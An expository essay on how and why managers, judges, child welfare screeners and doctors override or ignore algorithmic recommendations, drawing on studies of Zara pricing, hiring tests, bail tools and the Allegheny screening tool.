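*AI or human decisions* (2024), published by AICPA & CIMA, the accountants' association that commissioned the research, defines a high-quality override as one that anticipated a change in the model's own estimate of a part's chance of selling within three months. Suppose the model gives a brake disc a 20% chance and recommends not stocking it, but a manager stocks it anyway after hearing that a taxi company is opening nearby. The override counts as high-quality if the model later raises its estimate to 50%, but looks unwarranted if the estimate stays at 20%.

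Judging decisions by the model's later estimates is steadier than counting sales, because whether one store sells one disc in three months is largely luck, while an estimate draws on many sales. But managers get credit only for knowledge that is eventually reflected in the model's estimates. If the taxi company's orders never reach the model's data, a good decision could count as a bad one. A bad decision could also count as a good one, because a store can't record sales of a part it doesn't carry, so stocking the disc may itself produce the sales that raise the estimate. The 38% is best read as the share of decisions that the model's later estimates did not support.

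Revilla, Saenz and Seifert (2023), in *Human Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction*, studied forecasts for about 1,888 retail products. They found that human intervention helped most with long-range forecasts under low uncertainty, and least with short-range forecasts under high uncertainty. This conflicts with the idea that people help most when demand is unpredictable. One possible explanation is that some volatility has causes a manager can discover, such as a new customer, while some is unforeseeable, so adjusting for it only adds another guess.

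#### Whose approval the manager needed

Some stores belonged to the retailer and others to independent owners, who worried more about cash and tended to see the model as a ploy to sell them stock. Managers overrode the model about equally often for both, but they stocked less than it advised in only 7% of their overrides for company stores, compared with 37% for independent stores. Choi and colleagues conclude that this made decisions worse, since managers often left out parts that would probably have sold.

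An abstract of the same project, *(When) Does Human Intervention in Predictive Analytics Judgments Help Or Hurt?*, adds that analysts accountable for specific outcomes tended to go along with their evaluators' views at the expense of good judgment. Generalists such as sales managers made better overrides than specialists in inventory planning, while tenure, seniority and competence made no difference.

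Answering to a store owner changed the direction of managers' overrides but not their frequency, so a simple override rate would not show the effect. This is the closest the company studies come to measuring attribution. It is not a clean test, because independent stores may differ from company stores in other ways. According to AICPA & CIMA, the owners also had useful local knowledge, so the same conversation could give a manager both private information and a reason to please the owner.

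### Unsold clothes at Zara

Managers at the fashion retailer Zara had a different worry. Each country's manager sets the prices for its end-of-season sales, which last 10 to 12 weeks. In 2008, Zara tested software that recommended the prices expected to bring in the most revenue, and sale revenue in two pilot countries rose by 5.8%. Managers' pay increased with revenue, so the company expected them to follow the advice willingly. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023), in *Believing in Analytics*, examined what they did in the winter 2010 sales:

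| Countries where | Followed the recommendation | Set a lower price | Set a higher price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zara owned the stores | 61.0% | 22.6% | 16.4% |
| franchisees owned the stores | 46.4% | 38.5% | 15.1% |

Managers often cut a price when the software recommended leaving it alone. Before they had the software, they had looked at the run-out time, which is the remaining stock divided by current weekly sales. If a group of clothes wouldn't sell out before the end of the sales period, they usually marked it down. They also aimed to sell at least 90% of the initial stock.

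Managers kept that habit. In countries where Zara owned the stores, the chance of an override averaged 39% and rose by 0.9 percentage points for each extra week the stock was projected to take to sell out. A six-week difference therefore raised it by 5 or 6 points. Managers also made larger changes when stock was likely to be left over.

#### Why selling everything can lose money

Suppose a store has 100 shirts and will sell 70 of them by the end of the sales at €20, or all 100 at €12. The higher price brings in €1,400 and the lower one €1,200, so the store should charge €20, even if the 30 unsold shirts are then worthless.

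Cutting the price looks like prudent, experienced judgment to a manager who watches the share of stock sold, because it raises that share from 70%, well short of the 90% target, to 100%. But the cut also reduces revenue by €200, and revenue that a store never earned is harder to notice than unsold shirts.

Zara's software kept the layout of the old weekly reports, with stock and run-out times prominently displayed, so it drew managers' attention to figures other than the one its recommendations were meant to maximize. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca attribute the overrides to old habits and to the visibility of stock. Managers may also have feared that a superior would ask about the leftover clothes. The records can't rule this out, because superiors could see the unsold stock too.

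When they had more prices to set, managers of countries where Zara owns the stores overrode the software more, while franchise managers overrode it slightly less. The managers who worked for Zara sat together at its Spanish headquarters, and the researchers speculate that they felt a need to prove themselves to their peers. A similar concern about image made Almog's freelancers use AI less.

#### Changing the number on the screen

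In 2011, Zara began to show managers a revenue score, which was sale revenue divided by the value of the initial stock at regular prices. The score had no significant effect on adherence to the algorithm. A year later, Zara also showed each manager their own score from the same week of the previous year. Adherence among franchise managers then rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to managers of countries where Zara owned the stores.

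A score of 43 is hard to judge on its own. Managers who also see that last year's figure was 47 have a reason to worry about revenue, and perhaps a new reference point for measuring losses. The algorithm, the managers' authority and their pay rules stayed the same, so the result is decent evidence that information on a screen can change how often people override an algorithm.

Zara changed the screen for everyone at once, so this evidence does not prove that the change affected managers' adherence to the software. Managers in countries where Zara owns the stores are an imperfect comparison group because they had helped design the changes. UCLA Anderson Review's *Old Ways of Thinking Cause Managers to Disregard Analytics* notes that they had also begun to consider the revenue score before it appeared in the software. Adherence rose by 15 points among the franchise managers who had followed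 the software least and fell by nearly 5 among those who had followed it most. Some of that pattern may be regression to the mean, the tendency for extreme results to be followed by less extreme ones.

### Hiring against a test

A hiring manager who ignores a test score can claim to have seen something in the interview. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) tested that claim with data from 15 companies hiring for the same kind of low-skilled service job, similar to data entry or call-centre work. An online test rated applicants green, yellow or red, from most to least promising. Companies encouraged managers to consider the rating but let them hire whoever they wanted.

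The researchers judged hires mainly by how long they stayed. The median worker left after 99 days, and the companies paid for several weeks of training, so early departures were expensive. Among workers who had already left, greens had stayed 12 days longer than yellows, and yellows 18 days longer than reds. Introducing the test also lengthened the average stay, so the test provided useful information.

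Hoffman and colleagues counted an "exception" whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one went unhired, or a red applicant while a yellow or green one did. They reasoned that if managers made exceptions only when they had useful information that the test didn't capture, those who made more exceptions should end up with better workers. But across 445 managers and about 91,000 hires, managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner, even when their applicants had similar scores. At the companies that measured output, there was no sign that these workers were more productive while they stayed.

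This is good evidence against frequent overriding in these companies, though a manager whose exceptions were mostly bad may still have made some good ones. The data didn't include job offers, so if a green applicant turned one down and the manager then hired a yellow applicant, this counted as an exception even though the manager hadn't chosen to make one. The companies also didn't assign override rates at random, so managers who made many exceptions may have had green applicants who were weak in ways the test missed. The researchers tried to limit both problems with further checks, and the result held.

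The managers may have been biased towards certain applicants or mistaken about them. Any general reluctance to go against the test was evidently too weak to stop them. They worked in human resources and were unlikely to supervise the people they hired, so they may not have been affected much when someone quit.

### Two explanations that don't involve blame

Pride, pressure or bias could explain the poor overrides in these companies, as well as those by most of the bail judges Angelova and colleagues studied. The cause could also be unrelated to how an override looks or feels.

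#### Averaging every time

In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong propose that people average their own prediction with the algorithm's, using the same weights whether or not they know something useful. They call this naive advice-weighting.

Suppose an algorithm predicts sales of 100 units for each of two products. A manager correctly predicts 160 for the first because a television programme will feature it, which is information unavailable to the algorithm. The manager has only a hunch that the second will sell 140. If the manager splits the difference each time, the forecasts are 130 and 120. It would have been better to forecast 160 for the first product, where the manager had valuable private information, and 100 for the second, where the manager had none.

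In an online experiment, participants predicted demand for 20 products with an algorithm's help. They behaved much as the theory predicts, and this behavior increased their prediction error by 20–61%. In a second experiment, telling people which facts the algorithm used reduced error by 25%, even though they couldn't see how the algorithm combined those facts. In a third, the researchers steered participants away from averaging and towards using only their private information to decide how far to depart from the algorithm, and error fell by 34%.

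Averaging an algorithm's estimate with a corrected one can look like the effect of a deviation penalty. The judge in the earlier example should detain a defendant only when the risk is above 25%. The algorithm puts a defendant's risk at 40%, but confirmed news that he was in custody on his missed court date lowers it to 15%. A judge who averages the two figures gets 27.5% and detains him. An observer might conclude that the judge was afraid to release someone against the algorithm's advice, but the judge's mistake was averaging the figures. A note that the algorithm had no access to jail records might change the decision, but a guarantee that nobody would investigate it would not.

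The constant weight could reflect a high opinion of one's own forecasts, which also affected the choices in Dietvorst's experiments. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found that people checking facts with an AI's predictions gave the AI too little weight, mainly because they overestimated the precision of their own information and less because they doubted the AI.

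#### Never finding out

People might correct a bad rule if they saw enough of its results, but after many decisions they never see them. *Is your machine better than you?* (de Véricourt and Gurkan, 2022) presents a mathematical model of someone who supervises a machine and gradually learns how good it is. In its example, a doctor decides whether to perform a biopsy. The biopsy result shows whether the machine was right, but if the doctor decides against a biopsy, nobody checks, and the doctor's opinion of the machine doesn't change.

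Suppose the machine recommends biopsies for 100 patients, and the doctor agrees on 60 and overrules it on the other 40. Even if the machine was right about 30 of those 40, the doctor sees results only for the 60 they agreed on, and so can't discover that most of the overrides were mistakes. Researchers who study bail have the same gap in their data, but here it also misleads the person making the decisions.

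De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that, under some conditions, a person who can overrule a machine never learns whether it makes better decisions than they do, and keeps regularly overruling it without ever ignoring it completely. The person may also come to believe, wrongly, that the machine is better. In Neuroscience News' *Learning Bias, Not Distrust*, de Véricourt says that mistrust may therefore not be the only reason for systematic overriding. The result is theoretical, so it doesn't establish how many real overrides come from poor learning.

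The same problem arises in the companies, where managers often can't see what would have happened had they chosen differently. A hiring manager never learns how long a rejected green applicant would have stayed. A Zara manager who cuts a price sees the clothes sell, but not the revenue they would have earned at the higher price. With spare parts, the outcome is missing when the merchant follows the tool rather than when the merchant overrides it. A merchant who keeps a part flagged for removal finds out whether it sells, while one who removes it does not. An occasional sale of a flagged part could therefore make the tool look worse than it is.

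### Different managers, identical records

Override records can show which overrides made money if there is a good comparison. The experiments at the spare-parts retailer and Zalando provide the most reliable comparisons because the companies chose at random where to let managers decide. But profit doesn't reveal the manager's state of mind. A merchant might agonise over keeping a growing part that turns out to sell well, or keep a declining one with complete confidence.

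Overrides that never happened are even harder to study. Suppose four merchants remove the same part on the tool's recommendation, although a local garage has told each of them that it plans to order some. The company's database contains the same entry for all four, but their reasons differ. One expects trouble from a superior if the part stays and doesn't sell. Another averages the tool's prediction with the garage's news and gets an estimate just below the level at which the part is worth keeping. A third has come to overrate the tool because merchants never find out how well the removed parts would have sold, and the fourth is in a hurry.

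Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca point out a similar limit in their own data. They couldn't tell whether a manager who adopted the recommended price already had that price in mind or had dropped a different one after seeing it. A company could find out by asking managers to enter a price before the software shows its own. If it also decided at random whether superiors would see each override, it could measure how often managers gave up their own price because a superior would see the override.

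## What professionals say about overriding

An interviewer could ask the four merchants why they removed the same part. Researchers have asked hotline workers, judges and doctors similar questions, and some cited two of the merchants' reasons, fear of a superior and lack of time. The samples are small, and people may not know or admit why they decided as they did. But interviewers can ask whether an override felt like disobedience, which is not recorded in any database.

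### Accused of not using the tool

The Allegheny Family Screening Tool helps staff at a child abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports to investigate. It uses county records to score each report from 1 to 20, where a high score means authorities are likely to remove a child from the home within two years. A call screener recommends whether to investigate, and a supervisor decides. The tool labels an investigation mandatory if the score is 18 or more, but a supervisor can override this by giving written reasons.

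Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) interviewed nine call screeners and four supervisors for *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, and watched 11 of the 13 at work. These workers often had information that the tool lacked. One described a high score that seemed to come mainly from the records of a child's father, who was in jail and had no contact with the child. Nobody saw an immediate danger, so the staff overrode the tool. Screeners had also learned to recognise parents in custody disputes who kept reporting each other, which tends to raise the score.

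Even with reasons like these, overriding could feel like misconduct. An internal analytics team held monthly meetings about how often staff overrode mandatory investigations. Nobody knew of an official limit, but some workers believed they had exceeded an unspoken one in certain months. One worker described screeners who saw no safety concern in a report but asked whether the high score meant they had to assign it anyway. The worker would talk it through with them, "because you don't want to be accused of not using the tool". Some staff said they sometimes agreed with the score against their own best judgment.

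This is the clearest first-hand evidence in these interviews that overriding hurts the person who does it. It looks more like the flat cost, in McLaughlin and Spiess's terms, than the deviation penalty, because the meetings counted overrides whether or not they turned out to be mistakes.

Following the score also caused problems for supervisors. Caseworkers, who carry out the investigations, sometimes complained to a supervisor about the ones they were given. The supervisor had opened some of these only because of pressure to follow the tool, but caseworkers don't see the score, so the supervisor couldn't easily explain the decision or put some of the blame on the tool.

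Workers found the written reasons tedious, and some said the replies merely explained why the score had been right. They believed they disagreed with the tool less than before, partly because they had given up on improving it. A researcher who saw only a falling override rate might wrongly conclude that the workers had come to trust the tool.

#### The same override, described differently

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) is apparently based on interviews with the same 13 workers, so its interviews are not independent evidence. But it quotes a supervisor who sounded much more confident about refusing an investigation that the algorithm called for: "we're using real... information to make the decision and not numbers". People in one small office therefore described overriding the algorithm both as relying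 on better information and as something they could be accused of.

The official language also varies. The screen displays "mandatory", but the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) states in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* that supervisors have discretion to override the default and "do so regularly". Nobody has compared how often staff override the tool after hearing each description.

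County records show that from August 2016 to May 2018, supervisors used this discretion to decline investigations for 21% of the children flagged for mandatory investigation. Supervisors may never have seen some of these flags, because a technical fault made the tool display some wrong scores until December 2017, and Cheng and colleagues analysed the corrected scores. The records end three years before the interviews, so they can't show whether the monthly meetings reduced overrides.

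Whether these were good overrides depends on their purpose. Staff investigated 62% of Black children and 53% of white children, a gap of 9 percentage points. If the county had investigated everyone with a score of 15 or more and nobody else, the gap would have been 20 points. The tool was better than the staff at predicting the outcomes it was built to predict, but the staff were mainly trying to judge whether a child was in danger now. A supervisor can accept that a family's two-year risk is high and still think it is the wrong basis for deciding how to respond to today's phone call.

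### "Despite the risk score"

Judges seem to override with less unease. For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2024) interviewed 27 of the 61 judges who handled pretrial hearings in four large American courts and observed 50 hours of hearings in one of them. Most of the judges thought it acceptable to use their discretion when a score didn't fit their view of a serious charge. One compared the tool to a Tesla on autopilot, whose driver should still keep both hands on the wheel.

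A judge whom Esthappan calls Garcia routinely dismissed scores she thought were too high or too low. She gave the example of a 62-year-old charged with possessing about 0.1 grams of crack cocaine, whose high score came from a long criminal record. She said judges have to bring in their life experience. Esthappan later saw her detain a man with a low score because of the high-capacity magazine in his gun. The second override is easier to defend by Meehl's standard, because the tool had no information about weapons but had already counted the 62-year-old's record.

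Most of the hearings that Esthappan watched began with the judge announcing that a statistically validated risk assessment guided the day's decisions. When a score was politically inconvenient, judges habitually said "despite the [risk score]" and added a brief moral assessment of the case. That phrase is about as close as ordinary courtroom language comes to "against the data", and saying it didn't stop judges from overriding the score. Someone who says a phrase many times a week may barely notice it, so wording that affects people in a short experiment could lose its effect in a busy court.

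Judges also used scores to deflect blame. One said that when a victim wanted a defendant locked up, he would sometimes cite the score to justify doing something else. His account fits what Albright inferred from Kentucky's bail decisions, that judges can shift some of the blame for leniency onto a recommendation. But judges mostly feared releasing someone who then hurt somebody. In one county they spoke of a rule named after the local newspaper, which meant not wanting to appear in it tomorrow for a decision made today. Esthappan concludes that judges face no political consequences for harsh decisions that contradict a score.

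Lack of time also affects whether professionals override. A judge who otherwise liked to check how a score was produced said scores were most useful when he had run into court without reading the file. An Allegheny screener said people usually follow the tool more when they are in a hurry. An override takes time to think through, and these professionals may follow the tool simply because they don't have that time.

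Judges whose decisions often match a tool's recommendations don't necessarily agree with the tool. Esthappan cites a national survey in which 63% of judges said they always or often agreed with pretrial risk scores, and 79% said they always or often made decisions consistent with the tools' recommendations. So at least 16% of the judges often acted as recommended without often agreeing with the scores. Some may have been deferring to the tool, but others may have reached the same decisions for their own reasons.

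### Ignoring the tool

Court staff can also avoid the discomfort of overriding a recommendation by ignoring it. *Stanford scholar analyzes responses to algorithms in journalism, criminal justice* (Stanford News, 2017) reports that Angèle Christin of Stanford University studied three criminal courts in the United States and one in France, and found that many judges and prosecutors did not use risk tools. A former prosecutor told her, "I'd prefer to look at actual behaviors." According to Esthappan's summary of Christin's research, judges in one southern court effectively ignored the scores because they thought the scores policed their discretion and reduced their professional skill.

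Other officials work around a tool by adjusting what they enter until it gives the answer they want. An Allegheny hotline worker described a milder version: not wanting to "go super crazy on allegations" when filling in the form if that would raise the score unfairly. These cases are recorded as adherence even though the worker has in effect overruled the tool, so counts of overrides miss them.

In *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) found that judges in Pennsylvania almost completely ignored a sentencing tool introduced in 2020. The tool estimates a defendant's risk of reconviction, but judges don't see the score. For low- and high-risk defendants, a small box on a form reads "Additional Information", a suggestion that the judge order a background report before sentencing. Pruss interviewed 15 judges in five counties, along with probation officers and staff of the state's sentencing commission.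 Only two of the judges regularly consulted the tool, and neither could recall it ever affecting whether they ordered a report.

One judge said in the first ten seconds of the interview that they were "elected to be a judge, not a robot". Another refused to leave a defendant in jail for eight more weeks, waiting for a report, just "because some computer program said so".

Pruss found that these judges most often ignored the tool because they didn't find its suggestion useful, as they already had settled habits about when to order reports. Several didn't know where to find the suggestion on the form. One phoned a supervising judge during the interview, unable to believe that the county used such a tool. Defending their professional judgment was usually a secondary reason, and most of the judges said that they complied with the state's sentencing guidelines, which also limit their discretion.

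Judges who have never noticed an algorithm's recommendations can't feel disobedient for departing from them. If they order a report in every trial case, they will still appear to follow every recommendation to order one, and if they never order reports, they will appear to override them all.

Only 17% of the judges Pruss approached took part, and she discloses that she has supported campaigns against the use of such technology. But the judges who agreed to talk were probably more interested in risk tools than most, so it is more striking that they neglected this one. The sentencing commission's own analysis also found no change in how often judges ordered reports.

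### Dismissing a suicide-risk flag

Doctors worry more about having to defend an override later. For *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, Stroud, Curtis and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 psychiatrists and 21 family doctors from one health system in the American Midwest about four hypothetical situations, including one in which an AI identified patients at risk of suicide. A family doctor imagined talking to a flagged patient, sensing no acute danger, and then learning that the patient had died by suicide. The doctor wondered whether the flag would make them liable.

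Even a doctor who is nearly always right could worry about this. Suppose a doctor talks to 200 flagged patients, decides that 150 are in no immediate danger, and is right about 149 of them. Nobody is likely to review those 149 decisions. In the remaining case, the record will show that the AI flagged the patient and the doctor dismissed the warning.

Some doctors didn't think following an AI would protect them either. One psychiatrist thought a colleague who trusted the machine would still be at fault if the patient died. Another asked of AI-supported recommendations in general, "how do we defend that in court if something goes wrong?" These doctors may expect blame whether they follow the AI or override it, but mock jurors in most of the medical experiments were harsher on doctors who had overridden the aid.

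The interviews took place in early 2022 and used invented cases, so the doctors' answers show what they expected to fear, not how a real override felt. The doctors were also optimistic about AI overall. One family doctor had real experience with the ordinary warnings in medical software and would "quickly click through to get them out of my face". That sounds more like irritation than dread. A suicide-risk flag might eventually provoke the same reaction if it appeared often and was usually wrong.

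### A rule, a hint or something to try

An Allegheny supervisor sees the word "mandatory", while a Pennsylvania judge sees a vague phrase in a small box, so they understandably feel differently about departing from the advice. But people can also interpret identical advice in different ways. *Exploring non-adoption of tips for sequential decision-making*, by Lee and Sinchaisri, uses evidence from 247 people who played an online game about running a kitchen and then wrote about a tip they had received.

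The players assigned chopping, cooking and plating to virtual workers and tried to finish the orders quickly. Partway through, the game removed the chef, and the players received a tip from an algorithm: "Server should cook twice." The tip seemed wrong because the server was a slow cook, but the fastest possible solution required it. Lee and Sinchaisri found that players understood the tip in four ways. The last column of the table is an inference, since nobody asked the players whether they felt disobedient.

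| How players saw the tip | What they did | What departing from it would probably feel like |
|---|---|---|
| A rule | Looked for a plan in which the server cooked twice | Disobedience |
| A directional principle | Gave the server more cooking, without counting exactly | Applying the advice loosely |
| An option to try | Tested it, then kept or dropped it | Learning from a trial |
| Advice to ignore at first | Made their own plan, and sometimes came back to the tip | Using their own judgment |

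A player who had the server cook only once might have felt disobedient, or might not have felt they were departing from anything. One player wrote, "I thought of it as a rule and not a tip", though they acknowledged it was never presented as a rule.

These views also overlap. In a follow-up with 60 new players, 62% agreed that they had first seen the tip as a rule they had to work out how to follow, and 70% that they had seen it as an optional hint. People who said they preferred structure and rules were somewhat more likely to comply straight away (correlation 0.30), but this result is tentative because the researchers measured the preference with a single question.

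Some players tried to follow the tip and failed, which an observer could easily mistake for rejecting it. In the first two of the four rounds with the tip, players who said they intended to follow it were not significantly more likely to do so. In the follow-up, 47% said it was difficult to work out how to use the tip, and 38% said they had lost track of how often the server cooked.

These players had no supervisor, and their mistakes could not harm anyone. In a workplace, managers can strongly influence whether staff treat a recommendation as a rule. The wording of the recommendation could matter more than what an override is called. If a recommendation is marked "mandatory" on screen and a team meets every month to count the exceptions, calling an override "professional judgment" may not make it feel much less like disobedience.

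### What people say and what they do

In 2014, the Economist Intelligence Unit surveyed executives. According to The Irish Times' *Executive decision making often relies on gut instinct*, 59% called their approach to significant decisions data-driven or empirical, but only 10% said they would do what the data suggested if it didn't sit right with them. At least 49% therefore considered themselves data-driven but were unwilling to follow data they felt uneasy about.

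This survey is old, so it is weak evidence about overriding today's AI. Most of the other executives said they would have the data re-analysed, look for more information or ignore the data. Only ignoring the data is clearly an override. Applied Predictive Technologies, which commissioned the survey, sells analytics software and benefits from a finding that executives rely too much on instinct.

People can also view their own independence more generously than other people's. Nine of the 15 judges in Pruss's interviews volunteered that judges don't want anyone telling them what to do, but did not include themselves. Seven said their own sentencing was better than other judges'. These judges would probably call their own departure from a recommendation good judgment, but might call the same departure by a colleague stubbornness.

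Watching professionals work can correct some of what they say about overriding. One Allegheny call screener told Kawakami and colleagues that the score had never caused them to change a recommendation. But the researchers watched this screener decide against an investigation, see a high score, and switch to recommending one. The screener explained, "I have to recommend it," although the score was too low to make the investigation mandatory.
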